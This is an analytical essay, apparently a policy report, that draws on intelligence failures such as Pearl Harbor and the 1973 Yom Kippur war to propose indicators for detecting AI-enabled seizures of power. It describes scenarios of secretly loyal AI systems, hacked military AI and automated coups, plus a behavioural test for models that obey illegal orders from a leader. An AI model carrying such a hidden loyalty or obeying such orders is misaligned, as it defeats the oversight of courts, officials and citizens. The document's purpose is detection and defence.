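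Kahn best explains why nobody named Pearl Harbor as the target before 7 December. The Americans could not read Japan's naval code and had no spy in Tokyo, so better analysis would probably have made the general warning stronger but no more exact. Wohlstetter better explains why the Americans did so little about the warnings they had, especially Japan's destruction of its codes, which nearly all the witnesses took to mean war. Dahl is right that a general warning seldom moves leaders to act, but precise evidence was not enough either. On the morning of the attack, the Americans sank a submarine and tracked the incoming aircraft on radar, but poor organisation kept them from using either warning.

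### The Israeli "conception"

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked the territories that Israel had captured from them in 1967. The war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. Israel had a small standing army and relied on reservists. They needed about two days to mobilise, so Israel's defence plans assumed that military intelligence would provide at least that much warning.

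Israeli military intelligence, led by General Eli Zeira, worked from a theory that became known as "the conception". It had two parts:

- Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and above all to disable the main Israeli airfields.
- Syria would not launch a major attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

Israeli analysts thought Egypt would not go to war without long-range attack aircraft, along with Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. They did not expect it to have the aircraft for some years. The second part of the theory then ruled out a Syrian attack as well, whatever Syria's army was doing.

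The conception was originally based on good intelligence. One of its main sources was Ashraf Marwan, an aide to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor. Marwan had given Israel secret documents showing that Egypt's leaders considered the aircraft essential. But in October 1972, Sadat told his commanders to prepare for war with the weapons they had. Egypt now planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a narrow strip of the far bank, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect its troops from the Israeli air force. It no longer needed to destroy the airfields. According to Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the war, Marwan reported this change too, but Israeli military intelligence kept the conception.

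### How analysts explained the evidence away

In September 1973 Syria moved a large force towards the Golan Heights. Israel had just shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft, and analysts concluded that Syria had moved the force because it feared another attack. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army had taken up positions for an attack. His warning did not persuade the analysts, because they did not think Syria would fight without Egypt.

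Egypt disguised its build-up as an annual exercise, which was plausible because it had held such exercises before. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's southern command, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the exercise might be cover for an offensive. His superior did not pass them on.

On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. This was much harder to explain, because it was expensive, conspicuous and rare, and had no obvious connection with an Egyptian exercise. Analysts considered whether Moscow had quarrelled with the Arabs, expected Israel to attack, or knew that an Arab attack was coming. The Israeli army put its regular forces on their highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan, but did not call up the reserves. On 5 October military intelligence circulated a paper describing the new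 evidence of Egyptian preparations at length, but still judged the probability of war to be low. It based that judgement on the conception, reasoning that Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed.

Late that evening Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London, and told him that war would begin the next day. The message reached Israeli leaders before dawn. Marwan expected the attack around sunset, but it started at about two in the afternoon. Military intelligence had doubted his earlier warnings, partly because a war scare in May had not led to war. Meir approved a large call-up that morning and refused a pre-emptive air strike, fearing that Israel would lose American support. She acted on a specific warning from an excellent source, but it left about ten hours to prepare instead of the 48 the army had counted on.

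Israeli leaders also had reasons to hesitate that did not depend on the conception. Ikani notes that mobilisation would have damaged the Israeli economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The United States made a similar mistake, and an American post-mortem quoted by Batchelder in *Combating Surprise* called the US analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

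### The Agranat Commission and 7 October 2023

Israel set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. The interim report, published in April 1974, gave three main reasons for the failure. Military intelligence had held to the conception after it was out of date. Zeira had promised the army enough warning to mobilise, with no sound basis for doing so. In the last days before the war, analysts had explained away abundant evidence that did not fit the conception.

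The promise may have done as much harm as the theory, because it let commanders treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Bar-Joseph reports that Israel had special listening devices in Egypt that might have detected preparations for war, but that Zeira did not have them switched on in the critical days. His superiors believed the devices were working and were reassured when they heard nothing.

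The commission recommended dismissing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar, but did not hold Meir or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, personally responsible. It also wanted more than one organisation to assess the danger of war. Military intelligence later set up a small unit to argue against prevailing opinions. According to Proctor, warning analysts should concentrate on what is possible, while ordinary analysts tend to settle on the most likely outcome and maintain it as the agreed line. Reforms like these aim to encourage the first approach.

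Fifty years later, these reforms did not prevent another surprise. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, and that the border barrier would stop any large raid. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack, but analysts had judged it beyond the group's abilities. The night before the attack, Israel detected unusual activity, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Commanders discussed it, thought it might be an exercise, and did not put the border on full alert.

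Kahn's defence of the American analysts in 1941 does not apply to the Hamas attack of October 2023, because Israel had the plan. The failure was closer to that of 1973, but the conception had reflected what Egypt once intended, whereas Hamas had encouraged Israel to believe something that suited Hamas's own preparations.

### Can better organisation prevent such failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought leaders caused more of them than collectors or analysts did. No reorganisation could eliminate them, he argued, because the evidence is ambiguous and people must interpret it using what they already believe.

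Each remedy also has a drawback. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. If several agencies offer competing assessments, a leader can choose the most convenient one. An official devil's advocate soon becomes routine, and colleagues learn to discount the advocate's arguments. Betts favoured modest improvements and a certain tolerance for disaster.

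Even if Betts is right, any particular failure may have been avoidable. At Pearl Harbor, for example, a trained officer could have sat beside the switchboard. Histories of surprise also exaggerate how often warning fails because, as Ikani observes, successes are less visible and often stay classified. But tolerating disaster is poor advice when the disaster is permanent, as it would be with AI-enabled power concentration. Designers who accept Betts's argument should want safeguards that work even if nobody gives a warning, such as a rule that no single office can rewrite the instructions of a government's AI systems.

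Ikani argues that the words "success" and "failure" are too crude to show what needs fixing. She grades analysis, communication and political response separately, on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure. She counts the American warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, although it did not stop the invasion, because the analysis was accurate and the Biden administration accepted it. France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq two decades earlier.

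The typology distinguishes problems in 1941 that the word "failure" lumps together. Washington correctly expected war but misjudged where the attack would come. Its warning reached both commanders in Hawaii, but they did not share what else they knew, and they responded weakly. In 1973 Marwan's last message was communicated well and political leaders responded fairly quickly, but the earlier analysis had left them too little time. A reformer who knew only that both countries had been surprised might have chosen the wrong remedy, such as improving Israel's communications when the problem was its analysis, or revising theories of Japanese strategy to fix problems at the radar centre.

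The typology has a weakness here because Ikani built it from cases in which everyone eventually learned what had happened. If a leader takes control gradually and nobody notices, there may never be an agreed event to judge the warning against.

### Assumptions that could mislead a watch on AI

Choosing indicators requires some theory of how an attempt to concentrate power would work, so a warning system will have a conception of its own. Its designers can write the theory down, date it, and state in advance what would make them give it up. They need to do this for several common beliefs about AI and power.

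Analysts might assume that a coup always needs many soldiers. That has been a good rule, just as Israel's "conception" that Egypt would not attack without the aircraft it wanted was a good account of Egyptian policy in 1971. But Egypt found that missiles could do part of the work it had wanted aircraft for, and a plotter might find that automated weapons or an automated civil service could do part of the work of an army. An analyst who trusted the old rule would see that the soldiers were loyal and discount everything else. To avoid mistaking an opponent's usual method for a requirement, it helps to name the function, which here is making people comply, and list every means that could serve it.

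Analysts might also believe that no company could take power without a government's help. Even if this is true today, it could mislead them in the same way as the assumption that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts who trusted the government would also stop suspecting the company, so if they were wrong about the government, they would dismiss warnings about both. They need to assess each actor on its own behaviour.

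Analysts who believed that any serious attempt to concentrate power would break the law would have thought the invented country's leader harmless for most of the thirty months. Cutting costs explained the AI contracts and the unfilled vacancies as well as an exercise explained the Egyptian troops. Analysts should test an innocent explanation against its predictions, as they would any other. If the leader only wanted a cheaper tax office, the auditor should have received the full logs in month twenty-four. The auditor received a summary instead, which should have made analysts somewhat less confident in that explanation.

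Estimates of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models were not capable of a sophisticated secret loyalty, and a reader could easily take that as a lasting reason not to look for one. Americans made a similar mistake when they kept doubting the ability of Japanese pilots despite the evidence from China. Outsiders will also usually be judging an older system than a plotter inside a company would have. Any such estimate should include an expiry date.

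The expectation that an insider would speak up may be as unfounded as Zeira's promise of 48 hours' warning if only a few people know about the plot or if they have no safe way to report it. Both rely on a source that nobody has tested. Until someone has confirmed that employees can see the relevant changes and report them, analysts should record their silence in Grabo's "no information" column.

An army that buys an AI system may assume that the company has checked it for secret loyalties, while the company assumes that the army will do its own checks. Short and Kimmel made the same kind of assumption about each other's patrols and guns. Each organisation should have to show the other what it tested and what it found. A general assurance of good cooperation isn't enough, because it would have satisfied both commanders in 1941.

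The hardest belief to notice is that a particular leader is not the sort of person who would do such a thing. Northridge recalled American tourists returning from Japan in 1938, so charmed by their hosts that they did not want to hear about the massacre at Nanking. Analysts may feel the same way about a president they voted for or a company whose products they admire, and may be eager to hear the worst about a rival. They can test themselves by asking whether the same evidence would worry them under a leader they dislike. If it would, they should record it as an indication.

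## From routes to power to observable indicators

Designers of a warning system can set out their theory of how AI could concentrate power as a set of routes, each a sequence of steps that a given kind of actor could take to gain that power. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published nonplus's classification of the ways fewer than 25 people could end up controlling humanity's future. Its two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader come to about 8% by nonplus's estimate.

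The classification assumes that somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) this century, and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. A warning system can use the routes without accepting either assumption, because AI could replace an electoral commission's staff long before it became superintelligent. Analysts have to deduce some of the steps and obstacles because they have no completed case to study.

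### An autocracy overtakes the democracies

An autocrat already controls the courts and the army at home, so the difficult steps are abroad. Their government has to get enough computing power to overtake the leading AI developers. It then has to turn its lead into military or economic superiority, and use it before other countries catch up. It must also limit control of the AI to very few people, or the country will become dominant rather than a small group within it.

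The main obstacle is that rivals start ahead and can join forces. The companies that Stead and Hobbs list as dominating AI chips and computing capacity are all American or Taiwanese. Hadshar notes that no country produces more than a quarter of world GDP, so no government today could outspend all the others. Catching up would probably take years, and much of it would look like any large country's industrial policy.

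The last step, dominating other countries, is also open to anyone who seizes power in the country that leads in AI. Forethought thinks that country is the United States now and could be China in the future.

### A head of government allies with an AI company

In this route, the company has the models and engineers that the government lacks, while the government has lawful authority over the police, the army and public contracts. The leader needs better AI than courts, legislators and rival parties can use. The leader must then install it in government so that it obeys only one office, and disable the institutions that could reverse the result.

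In one Forethought scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency, and gains sole access to AI systems with superhuman skill in political strategy and law. The governing party wins landslides. The leader brings selective lawsuits against opponents, secretly stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, few people are able or willing to object.

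The most likely obstacle is that legislators, judges, officials or the company's own engineers will refuse to cooperate, but this becomes less likely as AI takes over their work. The first step in the scenario might be lawful and popular. A US congressional commission, among others, has called for a national AI project on the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project, and wanting such a project is not evidence of wanting a coup.

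### A company leader acts alone

A chief executive has no army and would have to get control of one or build one. The route starts with a technical lead. Cotra expects that once AI does most AI research, a company a few months ahead could quickly develop systems vastly stronger than its competitors'. It could sell the government systems that are secretly loyal to the chief executive, or keep the best ones and use them to design weapons.

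The main obstacle, according to nonplus, is the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The government becomes less able to do so if its police and army come to depend on the company's AI for their own defence, and a late attempt could even trigger the seizure. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its whole workforce and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small armed drones. Waiting for proof of hostile intent would have left the government too late to stop the company, but the company might have had no such intent until the government tried to break it up.

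### Officers, hackers and oligarchs

The usual obstacle to a military coup is other soldiers who refuse to join or decide to resist. Many coups succeed by persuading those soldiers that the outcome is already settled. Forethought imagines an army in which most personnel take advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The hard-to-avoid step is the army's dependence on one AI system, which the officers need not have arranged.

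Hackers could also take over automated weapons directly. They would need to break into many systems at the same time, which would be much easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software.

In the last route, which Hadshar described in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a handful of oligarchs gain power without a coup. Elections continue, and voters grow richer and choose whichever candidate offers them the most. Meanwhile, the oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The main obstacles are opposition from rival oligarchs and from dissatisfied voters, and both might fade so slowly that nobody could say when the change happened.

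### Fourteen candidate indicators

The routes share several steps. Anyone attempting one probably needs stronger AI than their opponents have, AI that obeys a very small group, some way to make other people comply, and overseers who are absent or uninformed. Indicators of these shared steps are especially useful because they work even if analysts suspect the wrong actor.

Proposed safeguards are a good source of indicators. Forethought suggests eight rules for the use of advanced AI, most of them aimed at a particular kind of coup. For example, no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should develop their AI with models from several independent companies. A breach of either rule would be worth recording, but it means little where no government has adopted the rule, because analysts will find such "breaches" everywhere. Adopting a rule therefore improves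 the indicator as well as making a coup harder. Similarly, a legal limit on reservists' service made longer service informative to Grabo's colleagues.

| Indicator | Route | What would count as an indication | Likely lead time | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One office commands autonomous weapons | Head of government; officers | Armed systems near the capital can act on one office's order, with no second approval | Months | Faster defence against missiles and drones |
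| 2. A leader acquires an automated guard | Head of government | A body outside the army's chain of command buys armed robots or drones | Months | Fear of assassination |
| 3. AI replaces officials who can refuse | Head of government | Within two years, an electoral commission, audit office or prosecution service loses half the people able to block a decision | One to three years | Savings |
| 4. Instructions rank a leader above the law | Head of government; company leader | The leader's office can change the instructions alone, or systems obey illegal orders more often when the leader gives them | Six to 18 months | Democratic accountability |
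| 5. Automated enforcement falls on opponents | Head of government | Opposition donors face investigation at three times the rate of government donors with similar finances | Weeks to months | Errors, or real differences in conduct |
| 6. Internal models pull ahead of public ones | Company leader; alliance | A company's best internal model is more than six months ahead of anything outsiders can use | Months, or weeks if AI speeds up research | Safety testing |
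| 7. Very few people may use the strongest systems | Company leader; alliance | Fewer than ten people have full access, and at least one is exempt from logging | Months | Security |
| 8. AI replaces the staff who train and secure models | Company leader | AI systems both write and approve changes to training, with no human review | Six months to two years | Productivity |
| 9. Auditors lose access | Head of government; company leader | An auditor can no longer see logs, training data or model internals, or now reports to the person under audit | Three to 12 months | Cost, leaks or poor work |
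| 10. An army depends on one AI supplier | Company leader; officers; hackers | One company's models design, run or advise more than half of the automated forces | One to three years | It has the best product |
| 11. A government centralises AI development | Head of government; alliance | One authority controls all advanced development, and the legislature cannot inspect it | One to three years | Protection against foreign spies |
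| 12. A company builds its own robotic industry | Company leader | Factories able to make drones run without outside staff or inspectors | Months to two years | Ordinary manufacturing |
| 13. An autocracy closes the gap in AI | Autocracy | Its share of world AI computing doubles in two years, and its leading laboratories stop publishing | Two to five years | Industrial policy |
| 14. Computing power concentrates | All, including oligarchs | One owner controls more than half of a country's AI computing | Years | Economies of scale |

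The thresholds and lead times are initial proposals. Before relying on a threshold, analysts should apply it to a range of governments and companies that nobody suspects of trying to concentrate power, and tighten it if many of them meet it.

The gap in indicator 6 is hard to interpret because it measures a lead in months, not in ability. Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for three months. If AI research then speeds up tenfold, those three months contain 30 months of progress at the old rate, but the measured gap stays the same. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. That would keep the gap near zero, but some dangers can arise without a gap, and indicator 6 would not detect them. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all the economic benefit, and a government that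 combines ordinary AI with an existing security apparatus to repress its citizens.

The restricted access in indicator 7 is often a sensible precaution, as when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos. The exemption from logging is more suspicious, because a company can keep a dangerous model away from the public and still record what its chief executive does with it.

For indicator 9, analysts need to know what access auditors had to begin with. Forethought argues that an audit for secret loyalties requires the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and the record of changes to it. Losing access to any of these could make an audit useless even if the auditor kept the position. Many companies may have no independent auditor at all. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and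 President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and doesn't assign a public authority to receive reports. This gives outsiders a poor baseline, but it isn't evidence against any one company, because the arrangement covers the large companies alike.

### One indicator worked through

Indicator 4 applies most directly to a head of government allied with an AI company. At some point on that route, the leader needs government systems to carry out orders that officials would have refused as illegal. The leader could take control of the systems' standing instructions, which would normally leave a document. Or the supplier could train the systems to defer to the leader, which might show only in their behaviour. The indicator therefore needs one measure for documents and another for behaviour.

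The first measure covers every AI system that can fine, arrest or disqualify someone, or use force. For each system, analysts count how many offices besides the leader's must consent to a change in its instructions. If the count is zero, they record an indication.

The second measure tests whether the system responds differently to an illegal order depending on who gives it. Lawyers write 200 varied orders that would be illegal no matter who gave them, such as an order to investigate a person's taxes because of their party. Testers give the system each order twice, in separate sessions, changing only whether it comes in the name of the leader or a junior minister. Most pairs should produce the same answer, and the result depends on the pairs that do not.

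If the sender's rank makes no difference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Suppose there are 12 such pairs, and in 11 of them the system obeys only the leader. The probability of a split at least that lopsided in the leader's favour is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. A reasonable threshold would require two things:

- The system obeys the leader on at least ten more orders than it obeys the minister.
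- Chance would produce so uneven a split less than 1% of the time.

A split of 20 to 10 meets the first condition but fails the second, because chance alone would produce it about 5% of the time. Even with both conditions, an office that tested 100 systems every three months could expect up to four false positives a year, so it should repeat the test with new orders before recording an indication. Testers also have to report how many illegal orders the system obeyed in total, because a system that obeyed all 200 from both senders would be dangerous even though it showed no preference for the leader.

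In the invented country, the first measure would have crossed its threshold in month 14, when the gazette announced that the leader's private office would write the instructions. The second measure, a test, could have crossed its threshold as early as month 20, when the office ranked the leader's directives above legal advice. If month 30 was too late to act, the first measure would have given 16 months of lead time and the second at most 10. If the test were run every 3 months, its lead time could fall to about 7 months.

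Analysts can test the innocent explanation, that the leader wants democratic accountability, by asking the private office to publish the instructions and let government lawyers block illegal orders. A leader who only wanted accountability could agree to both. Accountability would not explain a refusal, although another innocent motive, such as a real security concern, might.

The same measures work for a company, with the chief executive in place of the leader. The testers use orders that break the law or the company's model spec, the published document that describes how its AI should behave. Neither measure is much use against a well-made secret loyalty.

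### Measuring slow concentration

The oligarchs' route involves hardly any acts that a warning system could watch for, so the system needs to measure how power is shifting overall. The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, is an attempt to design such a measure. It is meant for politicians and the public to follow over time, as they follow the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

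The index starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, under which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. It breaks that relationship into parts that researchers could in principle measure separately:

- Bases: the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or computing power.
- Means: the ways A uses those resources to influence B.
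- Scope: which parts of B's behaviour A can affect.
- Degree: how likely B is to act as A wants.
- Domain: how many actors A has this power over.
- Costs: what it costs A to exert influence, and what it costs B to refuse.

How hard it is to refuse a powerful actor is a better indicator than the number of chips that actor owns. Two companies might own equal amounts of computing power, but one's customers could switch supplier in a day while the other's would need three years. Difficulty of refusal captures that difference, and it comes closest to showing whether people can still contest someone's power. If refusal became steadily harder for courts, regulators and voters, that would be a serious finding even if nobody had planned it.

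The index has no readings yet. Its designers have completed only the theoretical framework, the first of ten recommended steps for building such a measure. They suggest that experts from companies, government, universities and civil society settle the rest through repeated anonymous surveys (the Delphi method). Combining the parts into a single figure will hide information, because a fall in one part can cancel a rise in another. The separate figures would be more useful for warning than the total.

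A larger problem is that the index compares groups of actors, such as technology companies and civil society. In the invented country, power moved from a civil service board to the leader's private office, both part of the government, so the government's power over everyone else might have looked unchanged. Such an index would also need to measure how many people inside each organisation could stop a decision.

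Even a perfect index would measure how concentrated power is but provide little evidence that anyone was trying to concentrate it. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and has a maximum of 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In the chip market, NVIDIA's 83% share, as reported by Stead and Hobbs, contributes 6,889 on its own, far above that threshold. Good products and high development costs can explain this figure, and it would be the same whether or not anyone was plotting to gain power.

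A condition that is nearly always present, whether or not anyone is attempting to seize power, has a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose, using invented figures, that computing power is highly concentrated in 99% of the years in which somebody attempts to seize power and in 95% of the years in which nobody does. The ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04, so the concentration should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that an attempt is under way.

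Conditions still belong in a warning system, because they affect how quickly an attempt could succeed and how much damage it would do. They are also the main evidence for the unplanned decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would be sensible to list conditions separately from acts, because a combined list would always make a successful company look as if it were attempting a coup. Analysts could review conditions, such as indicators 13 and 14, once a year to decide where to look more closely, and review acts, such as the removal of an auditor, as soon as they happen.

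### How hard is it to seize an army?

Sceptics think several of these routes are close to impossible. Steckler (2026), who commanded a US Army company, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that people who worry about AI greatly underestimate how hard it is to take military power. Steckler is writing about AI systems that act against everybody, which would have to capture existing weapons, build their own, or persuade armed forces not to fight. A human plotter outside government would face much the same choice.

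The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally locked up, run by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other weapons, writes that AI agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Even drones described as AI-enabled need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Armed forces are also slow to replace equipment. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

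Steckler accepts that someone could overcome any single obstacle, but argues that the whole sequence is improbable. If a route needs five steps and each has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all five is one in 32, or about 3%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which is unlikely, because an actor with enough influence to win control of an army's AI contracts probably has enough to weaken oversight of those contracts too. There are also several routes, and a plotter needs only one of them to succeed.

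The argument is strongest against the hackers and the company leader. It makes dependence on one supplier (indicator 10) less alarming while soldiers still operate most weapons. It also suggests that a private robotic industry (indicator 12) would take longer to become a military threat, and be visible for longer, than the sudden drone army scenario implies.

It is much weaker against a head of government, who already commands the army lawfully and does not need to break into anything. That leader also does not need all two million troops. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. An army could be 95% human and still be vulnerable if the automated 5% guarded the capital. Indicator 1 therefore concerns the forces near the capital instead of the average across the army.

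Steckler's examples also suggest some better indicators. People have to fuel, arm and launch each weapon, and they can refuse. Analysts could count how many people must cooperate to move an armed unit from its depot to the capital, and record an indication if the number falls sharply. They could also watch for an army that retires crewed vehicles before the replacements are proven, or connects weapons to a network after years of keeping them off it. These changes take a long time and appear in budgets, so they might add a year or more of lead time. The usual innocent explanations are a shortage of recruits and a wish to keep soldiers out of danger.

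### The errors an autocrat cannot avoid

A different objection concerns what AI can do for a ruler who already has power. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that predictive surveillance creates a problem for autocrats that better engineering cannot solve. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags many innocent people, who may turn against the government. Raising the threshold angers fewer people, but the government then misses more threats.

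The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare, so even a small error rate can flag far more innocent people than opponents. In a hypothetical city of ten million people with 1,000 organisers of resistance, a system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would identify 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. People also adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. Local officials, whose careers depend on reporting stability, manipulate the figures they send to their superiors.

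Anastasopoulos and Lian find the result in China, where the government tightens control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials enforced strict covid rules for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests spread across the country, with demonstrators holding up blank sheets of paper. The government had a great deal of surveillance technology but still had to give way, and on 7 December it announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

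This is a reason not to treat the purchase of surveillance systems as a sign that a ruler is secure. Official boasts about those systems are even weaker evidence, since a government benefits when people believe it can see everything. The argument also complicates indicator 5. A badly calibrated tax system might investigate many opposition donors because it investigates many people of every kind. Analysts should check how often it wrongly flags the government's own supporters. Poor calibration is a good explanation if the errors fall equally on both sides, but not if they fall almost entirely on one.

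The objection is limited because false accusations restrain only a ruler who has something to fear from the people accused. In 2022, China's government still needed people to work and officials to enforce its rules. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. A ruler with such workers could set a low threshold for accusing people and ignore the anger this causes. The objection also has little bearing on an autocracy's attempt to overtake other countries, which depends more on chips and research than on finding dissidents at home.

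The thresholds could provide new indicators. Since March 2022 China has required large platforms whose recommendation systems can affect public opinion to file details of those systems in a national registry and to update the filings when the systems change. In any country that keeps such records, democratic or autocratic, analysts could track how many people its systems flag, how many appeals succeed, and whether the rules are loosened after a wave of complaints. A government that loosens its rules after protests is still accountable to somebody. If a government had always done this and then stopped while the protests and errors continued, that could be one of the few visible signs that it no longer had to respond to them.

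## Who can observe the indicators, and how they can be hidden

An indicator is useful only if somebody can observe and report it. Some evidence of AI-enabled power concentration is in public records, which anyone can read. Regulators and auditors can demand more, and only people inside a government or company know the rest.

### Three levels of access

| Who can see it | Typical evidence | Indicators from the list | Main weakness |
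|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Budgets, laws, procurement notices, appointments, new factories | Automated guard (2), officials replaced (3), centralised development (11), robotic industry (12), an autocracy catching up (13), ownership of computing power (14) | Many innocent explanations, and some records appear late |
| Regulators, auditors and legislative committees | Safety reports, tax data, defence contracts, use of computing power | Enforcement against opponents (5), auditors losing access (9), dependence on one supplier (10) | They rely on the organisation under scrutiny for their data |
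| Insiders | Internal models, access lists, training instructions, chains of command | Command of autonomous weapons (1), lead of internal models (6), restricted access (7), automated training (8) | Few people know, and they may lose their jobs if they speak |

Instructions that rank a leader above the law (indicator 4) can show up at any level. In the invented country, the gazette published the transfer of authority, the auditor asked for the logs, and about a dozen insiders knew what the new instructions said.

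Six of the fourteen indicators are public, but most of those are slow trends with legitimate explanations. The four that only insiders can see are closer to an attempt to concentrate power and usually give only months of warning. Public evidence is therefore most useful for deciding which institutions to examine more closely, but someone with inside access has to do the examining.

A legislature can change who is able to see a piece of evidence. If the invented country's law had required the auditor to announce any refusal of access, the public would have learned about the missing logs in month 24, six months before the tax authority's systems were used to target opposition donors.

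### Internal deployment

The largest blind spot is what AI companies do with models they have not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper warned in April 2025 that policymakers were concentrating on released systems and that delay in looking beyond them would create "a serious blind spot".

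Customers test a released model, competitors measure it and journalists look for its faults, but an internal model has no outside users to produce this evidence. It is also likely to be the company's strongest, since new systems exist inside the company first. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. A company whose AI speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping its best model than by selling it. Outsiders who judged the company by its public products would then miss its most capable systems. Stix and colleagues also warn that rapid internal progress could let a company accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions.

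Their argument is based on incentives. They acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use AI internally, so the argument is not evidence that any company is hiding something. They add that most of their concerns would also apply if a government took over a company's project.

Internal models still need chips and electricity, which gives regulators a partial view of their use. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 60% of them to serve customers. A year later it has two million and uses 30% for customers. The number left for internal work has risen from 400,000 to 1.4 million. The company may be training next year's product, but a regulator who knew the figures would have reason to ask what the extra chips were for. Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use computing power.

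Stix and colleagues propose measures that would create records that may not exist now. Companies would set formal tiers of access to internal systems, appoint a board and a team to oversee their use, and describe each system's abilities and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it. Whoever administered the tiers would then see any exemption for the chief executive. But companies would adopt these rules voluntarily, so a leader planning to misuse the systems could abolish them.

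### What the law reveals in late 2026

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's is in force. It took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024. The state duties listed apply mainly to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

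| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Companies must publish | A safety framework, and a risk report with each new released model | The same, with a more detailed framework | A summary of training data |
| Companies must tell officials | Serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours, the same summaries, and the owners of 5% or more of a private developer | Technical documentation, and serious incidents involving the most capable models |
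| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | No section in the act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

The state laws were written for other dangers. Both define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A bloodless takeover directed by a human leader fits none of these categories. The invented country's supplier could have obeyed either law without reporting anything about the takeover. A secret loyalty might count as escaping the user's control if it caused enough harm, but the company that built the model would write the assessment.

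Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the state may learn least about the route to power in which a head of government works with an AI company. A contract term that limits what a company may tell a state regulator is therefore worth recording under any administration.

The summaries of internal-use risks give officials information they would otherwise lack, but the public will not see them. California's summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need to know. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue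 for a company large enough to fall under these rules.

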